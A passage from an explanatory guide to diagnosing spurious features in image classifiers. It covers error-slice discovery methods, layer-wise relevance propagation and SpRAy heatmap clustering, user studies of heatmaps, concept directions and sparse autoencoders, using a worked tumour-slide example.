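Sometimes the input lacks the information needed for the answer. A scan may have too little magnification to show the cell nuclei, or the diagnosis may depend on a second stain. The test is to give pathologists exactly the images the network receives and compare their answers with diagnoses based on fuller evidence. If they also reach only about 98% and get many of the same slides wrong, the images probably lack information. An improvement after retraining with the missing information would confirm this.

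This check comes last because it takes a lot of specialists' time and may require new data. It also helps identify a spurious feature, since a model that relies only on colour will fail on slides that pathologists find easy.

### Finding failing groups that nobody has labelled

Several of these tests compare groups, which is difficult when nobody has recorded the property that defines them. Even when the records exist, breaking accuracy down by one property at a time can miss the problem. The colour-only tumour model is 98% accurate at both hospital A and hospital B, and 98% accurate on both healthy slides and tumours. Its failure appears only when the engineer breaks accuracy down by hospital and diagnosis together.

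Data from a new source can reveal the failure without any group labels. If a third hospital sends 500 healthy and 500 tumour slides, all stained pink, the colour-only model will classify them all as healthy. Its accuracy will be 50%, and every error will be a missed tumour. A smaller drop in accuracy, or a more even mix of errors, is harder to interpret because the new hospital may also have different scanners and patients.

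Without data from a new source, the engineer can look for patterns among the errors on held-out data. Training errors are much less useful once the network has memorised the exceptions to the spurious pattern, so *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires a separate validation set. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to a small share of the network's neurons.

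Memorised examples may still be identifiable. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applies a fixed change to each training input after training. The change flips the network's answer far more often on examples that contradict the spurious feature than on those that fit it. Using the detected examples to rebalance Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. The network also has to memorise mislabelled slides, so its answers on them would probably flip just as easily. Someone should therefore check the labels of the detected examples.

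#### How Domino groups errors

Automatic methods search for groups of similar examples on which a model does badly. The best known is probably *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022), which works in three steps.

First, Domino converts each held-out image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. For ordinary photographs, it uses CLIP, a network trained on images and captions so that an image and a matching phrase get similar embeddings.

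Second, it sorts the images into clusters. Each cluster j has a typical embedding, a mix of true labels and a mix of model predictions. An algorithm alternates between assigning images to clusters and adjusting the clusters, so as to maximise the sum over all images of the logarithm of

Σⱼ P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ,

where z is the image's embedding, y its label and ŷ the model's prediction. Raising γ gives labels and predictions more influence relative to appearance. For the tumour model, one cluster might contain purple slides with the label "healthy" and the prediction "tumour".

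Third, Domino describes each cluster with a phrase. It averages the embeddings in the cluster, subtracts the average embedding for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. For the purple healthy slides, that phrase might be "purple".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known failing group. It identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But when the failure came from a correlated feature, sorting the images by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's clustering. In the tumour example, this sort would put all the false alarms, which would all be purple, in one group. An engineer who suspects a spurious feature should try this sort first.

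#### Newer evaluations

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) compared several methods by counting how many of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster belonged to a known failing group. For ordinary networks, Domino averaged 53% on Waterbirds and between 44% and 75% on the three other datasets. K-means, a standard clustering method that ignores errors, reached at most 20%. But only 5% of all images in Domino's matched Waterbirds clusters came from the failing groups, so the less typical images in a cluster could easily mislead someone.

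In its developers' tests, CB-SLICE scored 78% and 83% on two Waterbirds models. The method works only on networks that first predict named concepts and then use them to choose a label. On Waterbirds, those concepts included the background, which is the spurious feature, so someone had already thought of it.

*Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, introduces DIM, a method for finding several weak subgroups in each class. DIM looks for directions in CLIP's embeddings that vary with the classifier's losses and outputs. It found 57.5% of the weak subgroups in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, compared with 35.0% for Domino. The paper defines a weak subgroup as one with below-median accuracy, which normally means two of the five in each class. Picking two at random would find 40% on average, so even DIM's result is modest.

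These percentages measure different things, and *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard evaluation. There is also no official list of real failing groups to compare against.

The methods can still find failures that existing records don't reveal. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added artificial hospital tags to chest X-rays and applied a version of Domino that used no diagnosis labels. It recovered groups whose accuracies matched those of the true hidden groups. On unaltered X-rays, it found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were around 90%. Breaking the results down by 20 recorded attributes, such as age and sex, revealed no group that weak. The weak groups did not match any of those attributes well, so someone would still have to work out what their images had in common.

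Clustering can also miss differences in how the images were made. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore such differences, so embeddings may not separate the affected images. This should matter less for a feature the classifier relies on, because its activations must encode that feature. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that clustering by the classifier's activations worked much worse overall than clustering by CLIP's embeddings, but that the gap was much smaller for correlated features.

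#### Checking what a cluster means

A person still has to interpret each cluster, and the obvious interpretation may be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector failed. The researchers then collected photographs matching each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

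Descriptions based on Domino's clusters were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs in a cluster were no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods select a group's failures even when the model does well on the rest of the group.

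If every slide in a failing cluster has a tissue fold, the engineer should measure accuracy on all folded slides, including those outside the cluster. If the model gets most of them right, folds don't explain the failures.

### From symptom to likely cause

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Experts find that correct answers to the missed items also fail | Faulty test items |
| A pathologist who re-reads the missed slides agrees with the model | Wrong labels |
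| One source or date does badly and has missing or abnormal inputs | Data-processing bug |
| Accuracy falls when each patient's slides stay on one side of the split | Leakage |
| The network cannot fit 20 slides, or a new learning rate improves every group | Optimisation trouble |
| A larger network improves training and held-out accuracy in every group | Too small a model |
| Experts miss the same slides when they see only the model's input | Missing information |
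| The missed slides have correct labels and look easy to experts, and accuracy collapses on balanced data | Spurious feature |

More than one row can apply, and fixing one cause may expose another.

Analysing the model's internals is worth the effort when the last row fits but the responsible feature is unknown. If the laboratory already suspects colour, it can just recolour some slides and see whether the predictions change. But if slides from the two hospitals also differ in thickness, sharpness and scanner marks, internal analysis can narrow down the candidates. It is also useful when there are too few errors to cluster, as in the laboratory's small held-out set, or none at all because colour matches the label on every slide.

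## Finding the feature with heatmaps of the input

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. For an image, the parts are usually pixels, and drawing the scores as colours gives a heatmap the same size as the image. If a slide's heatmap is brightest over a scanner mark in the corner, the laboratory has reason to suspect that the model relies on the mark, even if nobody had thought of scanner marks before.

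### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a widely used way to compute such a map. It starts with the model's score for one class, such as the logit for "tumour", and divides it among the units of the last hidden layer according to how much each contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units of the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. Each unit's or pixel's total share is called its relevance.

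Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the rule as

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j.

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is what unit i in the previous layer contributed to unit j, usually unit i's activation times the weight between them. For each unit j, the fractions add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and the pixels' scores add up to the model's output. Researchers call this property conservation.

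A network small enough to compute by hand shows how this works. Suppose it receives two measurements from a slide instead of pixels: the amount of purple, x₁ = 4, and the irregularity of the cell nuclei, x₂ = 1. It has two hidden units, which output zero whenever their sum is negative, and one output, the score for "tumour":

- h₁ = x₁ + 6x₂ = 10
- h₂ = x₁ − x₂ = 3
- f = h₁ + 2h₂ = 16

The first hidden unit contributes 10 to the output and the second contributes 2 × 3 = 6, so these are their relevances. The next step divides each relevance between the two inputs.

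| | From h₁ | From h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to divide | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Purple | 10 × 4/10 = 4 | 6 × 4/3 = 8 | 12 |
| Nuclei | 10 × 6/10 = 6 | 6 × (−1/3) = −2 | 4 |

Purple accounts for 12 of the 16 points. The −2 arises because irregular nuclei lower h₂, which lowers the score for "tumour". In a heatmap, negative relevance marks parts of the image that counted against the class. Delzer and Bender describe a network that was meant to recognise smiles but had learned to use a watermark, which was usually bolder on smiling faces. On one unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the mouth had positive relevance for "not smiling" and the watermark had negative relevance.

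#### How gradient maps differ

A gradient map scores each input value by its gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that value. In the small network, the gradient is 3 for purple and 4 for nuclei, so a gradient map would rank the nuclei first, although purple supplied most of the score. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain more generally that gradients describe how the output varies near an input, whereas relevance propagation breaks down the output itself.

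Multiplying each gradient by its input value gives 12 and 4, the same as the relevances. The two methods agree here because the network is simple and has no constant terms. Engineers often modify the propagation rule, for instance by adding a small number to the denominator so that the fractions don't become enormous when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

Other methods refine the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. It then multiplies the result by the difference between the input and the baseline. Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient passes through units that output zero for negative sums.

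None of these scores necessarily equals the effect of removing a feature. If purple dropped to zero in the small network, h₁ would be 6 and h₂ would be 0. The output score would fall by 10, from 16 to 6, although purple's relevance was 12. A heatmap can suggest which feature to test, but the engineer still has to change the feature and see what happens to the output.

### The horse classifier

The best-known spurious feature revealed by a heatmap is probably a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers that scored very well on horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small patches of an image as a list of statistics.

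In the neural network's heatmaps, the horse and rider had the most relevance, while in the Fisher vector classifier's, relevance was concentrated in the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which was distinctive of that class. Users of the benchmark had overlooked the tags, since people rarely look through thousands of images one by one.

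The researchers then tested the suspicion by editing images. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap because they changed only the tag.

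A spurious feature may appear in only some of a class's pictures, as the tag did. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have recognised many of those in some other way, and their heatmaps would not have revealed the tag. An engineer who looked at the heatmaps of 10 random horse pictures would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of seeing no tagged picture. If a mark were on 1% of the pictures, the chance of missing it would still be 37% after 100 heatmaps.

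#### Following relevance during training

Heatmaps can also show when a model's strategy changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed networks as they learned to play the video game Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. For each type of object, they divided the average relevance of its pixels by the average relevance of all pixels on the screen. Early in training, the paddle became more relevant as the networks learned to control the ball. Later, relevance moved to the corners, where the networks had learned to dig tunnels through the wall.

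This measure could be useful during a plateau. If the tumour model relied on a scanner mark, the laboratory could compare the average relevance of the mark and the tissue after every few rounds of training. A drop in the mark's relevance would suggest that the network was starting to use the tissue, even if accuracy had not yet changed.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Examining heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person only has to look at a few from each. If a model has several ways of recognising horses, each should produce its own kind of heatmap. The method has five steps:

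1. Compute an attribution map for every image of a class. The researchers shrink the maps to a common size, which speeds up the later steps and makes the comparison less sensitive to small differences.
2. Build a similarity graph, in which each map is a point and a line joins each map to its nearest neighbours. Delzer and Bender give a common formula for the strength of the line between maps h_i and h_j: s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²). This is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls.
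3. Compute the graph's Laplacian, L = I − D⁻¹S. S is the table of all the similarities, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each map's similarities. Then find the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues.
4. Describe each map by its entries in those eigenvectors, which reduces thousands of pixel scores to a handful of numbers, and run an ordinary clustering algorithm on them.
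5. Look at images and heatmaps from each cluster to work out what the model was using.

To illustrate the third step, suppose there are four maps. Maps 1 and 2 highlight a tag, and maps 3 and 4 highlight a horse. Two maps have a similarity of 1 if they highlight the same object and 0.1 if they don't. Each map's similarities to the other three then add up to 1.2, and the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The eigenvector for 0 has the same value for all four maps, so it doesn't distinguish them. The eigenvector for 0.33 is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the tag maps from the horse maps.

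The eigenvalues also suggest the number of clusters. If the similarity between tag maps and horse maps were zero, the graph would split into two separate pieces and have two eigenvalues of zero. Here the second eigenvalue is 0.33, slightly above zero, and the third is 1.83. A large gap after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, indicates two clusters.

On the horse pictures, the method found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier. One used the horse and rider, and another used wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two used the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. The tag formed two clusters because its position differed, so the number of clusters can differ from the number of features.

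SpRAy also found a problem in the neural network that had looked sound on horses. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers' software filled in the borders of other images. On aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this.

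### How well the clusters match the true groups

The horse and aeroplane cases show that SpRAy can find a spurious feature, but not how often it does. Delzer and Bender measured this on several datasets whose true groups they knew. They used 1,000 images from each dataset, with only 10 in each minority group, and calculated relevance for units inside the network as well as for pixels. In the table, "true members" are images that SpRAy correctly placed in a minority group.

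| Dataset and spurious feature | Class | Images placed in the minority group | True members, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | Dark squares | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, background brightness | Bright squares | 11 | 9 |
| CelebA, watermark opacity | Not smiling | 30 | 6 |
| CelebA, watermark opacity | Smiling | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, stain colour | Healthy | No usable group | – |
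| Camelyon17, stain colour | Tumour | 11 | 8 |
| CelebA, gender | Blond and not blond | No usable groups | – |

The result for background brightness was nearly perfect. For watermark opacity, SpRAy found 6 of the 10 true members of one minority group but mixed them with 24 other images, so an engineer looking through the group would mostly see the wrong kind of watermark. For gender, the researchers could not get usable groups.

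The poor result for watermarks surprised the researchers, because the original demonstration of the method used a copyright tag. But only some of the horse pictures in that demonstration had a tag, whereas every face in the researchers' dataset had a watermark and only its opacity varied. A faint watermark can also blend into the background. Gender is even harder, because a network has to infer it from many cues in different places, such as hairstyle, beard and make-up.

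Small minority groups explain only part of the difficulty. Another version of Camelyon17 had 250 healthy images from each hospital. SpRAy's two groups of healthy images were 71% and 65% correct, not far above the 50% that random sorting would give. The network trained on that version relied less on colour, which may have made the heatmaps from the two hospitals harder to tell apart.

#### Clusters around other features

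When SpRAy failed to find the intended groups, it sometimes found others. A few of the Camelyon17 images from the pink-stained hospital had a black bar in them, and all of those in the sample were healthy. SpRAy grouped the images by whether they had a bar instead of separating pink from purple. In the version of CelebA where gender was the spurious feature, it often grouped the faces by background colour.

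Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they needed labels for stain colour and gender. A cluster of images with black bars would still be useful to an engineer who doesn't yet know what is wrong, since a bar that appears only on healthy tissue could also be a spurious feature. But an engineer who found the bars and stopped there would miss the stain colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bars or the backgrounds, so they could not measure how much those features reduced accuracy.

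#### The amount of manual work

SpRAy's fourth step is automatic in principle, but when Delzer and Bender tried four clustering algorithms, the results were almost never usable. Only DBSCAN occasionally worked. They suspect the algorithms failed because one group was about fifty times the size of another. They instead plotted the maps as points in two dimensions and drew boundaries around the clusters by hand.

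The researchers used t-SNE and UMAP to make the plots. UMAP separated groups more sharply but tended to split the majority group into several pieces, which could mislead someone who did not know how many groups to expect. t-SNE gave smoother plots with less obvious boundaries. The researchers recommend making several plots and comparing them.

The most important setting was the layer at which they calculated relevance. For background brightness, a layer in the middle of the network worked better than one near the end. For most other features, one of the last layers worked best. Choosing a layer by how clear its heatmaps looked was unreliable. On CelebA, heatmaps that made sense to a person often produced poor clusters, and on Squares, less readable heatmaps often produced excellent clusters.

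The researchers needed a lot of trial and error to find good settings, and they knew which groups they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have obtained the same results, so the figures in the table are probably better than an engineer would get without knowing the spurious feature. The errors also carry over to any repair that relies on the labels.

### Changing features instead of mapping them

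*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) compares SpRAy with the paper's own tool, Detect, which edits images. Detect uses an image generator whose internal settings each control a fairly specific property, such as eyebrow height or lighting. It changes one setting at a time and records how much the classifier's output changes. A second model that can interpret images then checks whether the edit changed anything relevant to the task. If the edit changed nothing relevant but the output still changed by more than 40%, Detect labels the property as spurious.

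The researchers tested two networks that recognised whether a person was wearing glasses, with accuracies of 99.7% and 99.2%. In the first network, 86 of the 415 edits with a large effect (21%) had nothing to do with glasses, compared with 113 of 168 (67%) in the second. The second network thus seemed to depend much more on irrelevant properties, even though its accuracy was almost the same. The first was sensitive to details such as eyebrow height, and the second to broader properties such as face width and lighting.

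SpRAy's results on the same task were much less clear. The eigenvalues suggested nine clusters, but the plot showed mostly one continuous cloud. Many heatmaps highlighted the area around the eyes, and Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the network was using the glasses or something near them.

The researchers conclude that SpRAy does not reliably identify such features, but their comparison with Detect is weaker evidence than the tests by Delzer and Bender. The researchers wrote their own version of SpRAy and judged its clusters by eye. Nobody had planted a spurious feature in the data, so neither method could be scored against a known answer. Detect is also limited, because it needs a good image generator for the subject and changing one setting can slightly alter other properties. The researchers note that general-purpose models cannot reliably judge which properties matter in medical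 images, which would be a serious obstacle for the tumour laboratory.

### Whether heatmaps help people

An accurate heatmap is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Two studies by overlapping teams tested whether people do. The teams built models with known spurious features and asked participants whether they would recommend the models.

#### The 2020 study

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs. They put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. Given only the backgrounds, the network was still right 97% of the time, so it had learned to use them.

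They then checked whether 15 attribution methods highlighted the background. They compared each method's heatmap with a reference map that placed all the relevance on the background, weighted by how the method scored that background with no animal present. The structural similarity between the two maps, which is 1 for identical images, ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. By this standard, every method detected the background.

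The 54 people in the study did less well. They played the role of quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then said whether they would recommend selling the model, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Heatmap method | Sound model, median rating | Model using the background, median rating |
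|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

With two of the three methods, the median rating fell by two points, so the heatmaps may have helped. Most participants also said the heatmaps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. But the ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants were unsure about the model.

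Participants more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, but they did so mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. The heatmaps were little help. Heatmaps of the same training image from a network that had learned its correct label and one that had learned a wrong label had a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99.

The researchers also replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. Maps from guided backpropagation and some variants of relevance propagation hardly changed when the later layers were randomized, although those layers help determine the answer. An engineer can run the same check before trusting a method. If the heatmap looks the same after the last layers are randomized, it is poor evidence of how the model reached its decision.

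#### The 2022 study

In the first study, the spurious feature filled the whole background. In the second, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) looked at less obvious features and at whether it mattered that people knew about them. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

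They counted a model as relying on a signal only if adding the signal to other images changed the model's answer to the class associated with that signal more than 85% of the time. For a sound model, the figure had to be below 10% for every signal and class. They tested attribution maps alongside concept activation, which measures how strongly a model responds to a property the user names, and training point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

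When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the attribution maps usually highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to a map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

The maps also gave false positives. On the dog photographs, the maps' similarity to the tag-only map ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and from 0.73 to 0.81 for models that did not. With the plain gradient, maps from the model that did not rely on the tag were slightly more similar to the tag-only map than maps from the model that did, so a bright tag in a heatmap is not enough to show that the model uses it.

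For an unknown signal, the researchers considered an engineer who has only images without the tag. On those images, three of the four methods gave maps for the sound and faulty hand X-ray models that were only weakly similar, at 0.35 to 0.39. This difference wouldn't normally help the engineer, who has one model and no sound version to compare it with. The map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

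The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told a randomly chosen group, but not the others, about possible spurious signals.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
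| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who had not been told what to look for did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever type of explanation they used. Among those who had been told, only the group using concept activation rejected them. People using heatmaps gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 in both cases.

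Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can identify a model's reliance on a spurious signal if the signal is visible and the user already suspects it. Their user study supports a narrower claim for heatmaps, which could highlight a known tag, but participants did not act on it reliably. Adebayo adds in his 2022 doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, that these explanations offer no direct way to fix the errors they reveal.

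These results are compatible with the horse case. Lapuschkin's team were specialists who compared two models, saw an odd heatmap and then edited images to test their suspicion. The participants in the studies had to judge a model from a few pictures and could not edit anything. The studies show that heatmaps are a poor basis for approving or rejecting a model, but they did not test how useful heatmaps are for suggesting experiments.

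The choice of heatmap matters even when the engineer already suspects a particular feature. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the feature and computing relevance for the class associated with it. If a scanner mark is common on tumour slides, for example, the engineer would map the "tumour" score on slides with the mark, ideally including some of healthy tissue.

### Features that a heatmap cannot separate

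A heatmap shows which pixels are relevant, but not which of their properties the model used. This is a serious problem for the tumour classifier, because stain colour and cell shape occupy the same pixels. Cell nuclei often take up a lot of stain, so a model that used only colour could produce a heatmap that highlights the nuclei. A pathologist might reasonably take this as evidence that the model was using cell shape.

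Features spread over the whole image can also be hard to see in a heatmap. If a purple cast contributes a little at every pixel, the heatmap may be faint everywhere, with no suspicious spot. The same applies to blur, brightness and image texture. Delzer and Bender point out that two such features, for example a colour cast and a background texture, are especially hard to judge together because their contributions overlap throughout the image.

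Recolouring slides gets around this if the laboratory already suspects colour. If it doesn't, measuring relevance inside the network may help. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern across the image. One channel might respond to colour and another to the shape of nuclei, even though both cover the same pixels. Clustering slides by the relevance of these channels can separate strategies whose heatmaps look alike. But the scores no longer form a picture of the slide, so the engineer has to find out what each channel responds to.

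## Finding the feature in the model's activations and testing that it is used

The most direct way to find out what a unit or channel responds to is to rank inputs by how strongly they activate it and look for what they have in common. An engineer can do this without already suspecting a particular feature. Moderate activations can reveal more about a spurious feature than the strongest ones, though most people look only at the strongest.

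### Reading single units

In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts in artificial images. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. They ranked images by the activation of the output unit for "square", the logit for that class. The six images with the highest activation all showed large squares, in no particular position. Of six images with an activation near zero, three showed other shapes on the left, where squares usually were, and others showed squares elsewhere. Only the images with an activation near zero suggested that the network used position.

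The tumour classifier would behave similarly. A purple slide with an obvious tumour gets a high logit from both colour and cells, so the top-ranked slides would look reasonable even if the model relied heavily on colour. The logit is near zero when colour and cells point to different diagnoses with about equal strength, as on purple healthy slides and pink slides with tumours.

O'Mahony and colleagues tried this on the CelebA hair-colour task. For each of the network's two output units, they took the 2,000 images with output values closest to zero. After removing duplicates, they had 3,839 of the 162,770 images (2.4%), which contained 55.1% of the network's errors. They then used BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, to check whether each person was blond, and removed the 1,679 images where its answer contradicted the label. They sorted the rest into three clusters and looked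 at 50 images from each.

One cluster contained oddly lit pictures, and another contained women with hair between blond and brown, so the network's uncertainty about both was understandable. The third contained people with short hair or a large chin who were clearly blond, so the researchers concluded that the network associated blond hair with feminine features. No cluster revealed this when they clustered the whole collection instead of only the pictures with moderate activations. Retraining the last layer with images from the third cluster raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 85.5%, which suggests that they had found the right feature.

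If BLIP also associated blond hair with women, its output would tend to contradict the labels of blond men, and the BLIP step would then remove the images that the engineer most needs to see.

Units in earlier layers are harder to interpret because they have no class names. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues interpret a unit by collecting the images that activate it most, drawing a heatmap of where in each image it is active, and altering the images to increase the activation, which exaggerates whatever the unit responds to. Judging by its top images, one unit could have been responding to sky, water or ground, but the heatmaps highlighted the ground.

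They used units interpreted in this way to explain an image classifier's errors. The classifier misclassified 30.9% of purse images overall, but 41.8% of those on which a unit for buckles had a low activation. For monasteries, the error rate was 24.8 percentage points higher when the image showed little greenery. Relying on greenery is a different fault from relying too heavily on buckles, because a buckle is part of the purse. The units came from a second network, which the researchers chose because its training makes units easier to interpret. The units' activations therefore describe the images, and the classifier under inspection may not contain matching units.

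### Concept directions

A single unit often responds to several unrelated properties, and a network can spread one property over many units. Purple stain might slightly raise some activations and lower others, so no single unit looks like a colour detector. A concept direction can capture this pattern across units because it is a vector in the layer's activation space along which the presence of the property varies.

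The engineer needs a specific feature to test for and examples labelled for it. For stain colour, let q be 1 for a purple slide and 0 for a pink one, and let a be the list of activations in the chosen layer.

One method trains a linear classifier to predict q from a. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights serve as the direction. The other method calculates

v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

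separately for each unit. This is the slope of the line that best predicts the unit's activation from q. Since q is either 0 or 1, v is simply the average activation on purple slides minus the average on pink slides.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose a layer has two units with activations q + n and n, where q is the colour and n is the thickness of the tissue, which is unrelated to colour. A classifier can recover the colour exactly by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). The covariance direction is (1, 0), because only the first activation changes with colour.

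This matters when the engineer measures how strongly the output responds. The sensitivity score is

S = ∇f(a) · v,

the gradient of the output f with respect to the activations, multiplied entry by entry with the direction and added up. If the output rises by 3 for each unit of thickness and ignores colour, the gradient is (0, 3). The covariance direction then gives a score of 0, which is correct. The classifier's direction gives −3, which wrongly suggests that purple counts against the class. The classifier's weights are good for detecting colour, but they also include corrections for other properties.

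In the small network used to illustrate relevance propagation, one more unit of purple raised both hidden units by 1, so the direction is (1, 1). The output was h₁ + 2h₂, so the gradient is (1, 2) and the score is 3, which is the amount by which the output rises. In a larger network the gradient changes from image to image, and engineers often report the share of a class's images with a positive score. They should also report the score's average size, since a tiny positive effect on every image would give a share of 100%.

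#### Why the examples should come from one class

Suppose that changing a slide's stain from pink to purple changes the activations by a vector c, and changing healthy tissue to tumour changes them by a vector t. In the laboratory's collection, 98% of purple slides show tumours, compared with 2% of pink slides. The difference between the average activations on purple and pink slides is therefore

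c + (0.98 − 0.02)t = c + 0.96t.

This supposed colour direction reflects cancer almost as much as colour, so a model that judged only the cells could score highly on it. If all the slides are healthy, the cancer term t drops out and the difference is the colour term c.

However, v is noisy because only 10 healthy slides are purple. If each unit's activation varies between slides with standard deviation σ, the error in each entry of v has standard deviation σ√(1/10 + 1/490), or about 0.32σ. In a layer with 512 units, those errors form a vector about 7σ long, which could be longer than c. Recolouring the 490 pink healthy slides gives a much better estimate. The engineer subtracts each slide's activations from those of its recoloured copy, which cancels everything except the colour.

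Even a carefully estimated direction may include a related property. O'Mahony and colleagues cite earlier work in which the directions for "blue" and "sky" were entangled. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proposes whitening the activations (rescaling them to remove correlations between units) before fitting a linear classifier. The main limitation is that someone must already suspect a particular feature. A concept direction can confirm that the model responds to stain colour, but it won't reveal a scanner mark that nobody has labelled.

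### Searching with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate directions without a named suspect. It encodes a layer's activations a as a long list of feature activations z, then tries to reconstruct a from them:

z = ReLU(W_e a + b_e), â = W_d z + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ_s Σ_j z_j.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ_s sets the balance between them. Some versions penalise the number of non-zero features instead of the sum of their activations. Each feature j has a direction d_j, which is a column of W_d. There are usually several times as many features as units.

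Reading thousands of features would take too long, so the engineer first ranks them by their estimated effect on the model's output. Setting feature j to zero changes the reconstruction by −z_j d_j, so the output changes by about −z_j(∇f · d_j). The engineer ranks features by the average size of this change over held-out slides. Averaging over only the misclassified slides moves the features behind the errors closer to the top. Because the formula is only accurate for small changes, the engineer next sets each top-ranked feature to zero in turn and measures the actual effect on the output, then looks at slides that activate those features strongly and moderately.

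#### Formatting in reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that favoured answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, even when a plain answer was more accurate.

They already suspected formatting, so they ranked features using matched pairs of answers instead of the output gradient. They had a language model write a formatted and a plain version of 500 answers, with the same words in both. A feature ranked highly if formatting raised its activation by a large and consistent amount. Most of the top candidates were in the model's second to fourth layers. One was active on the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown.

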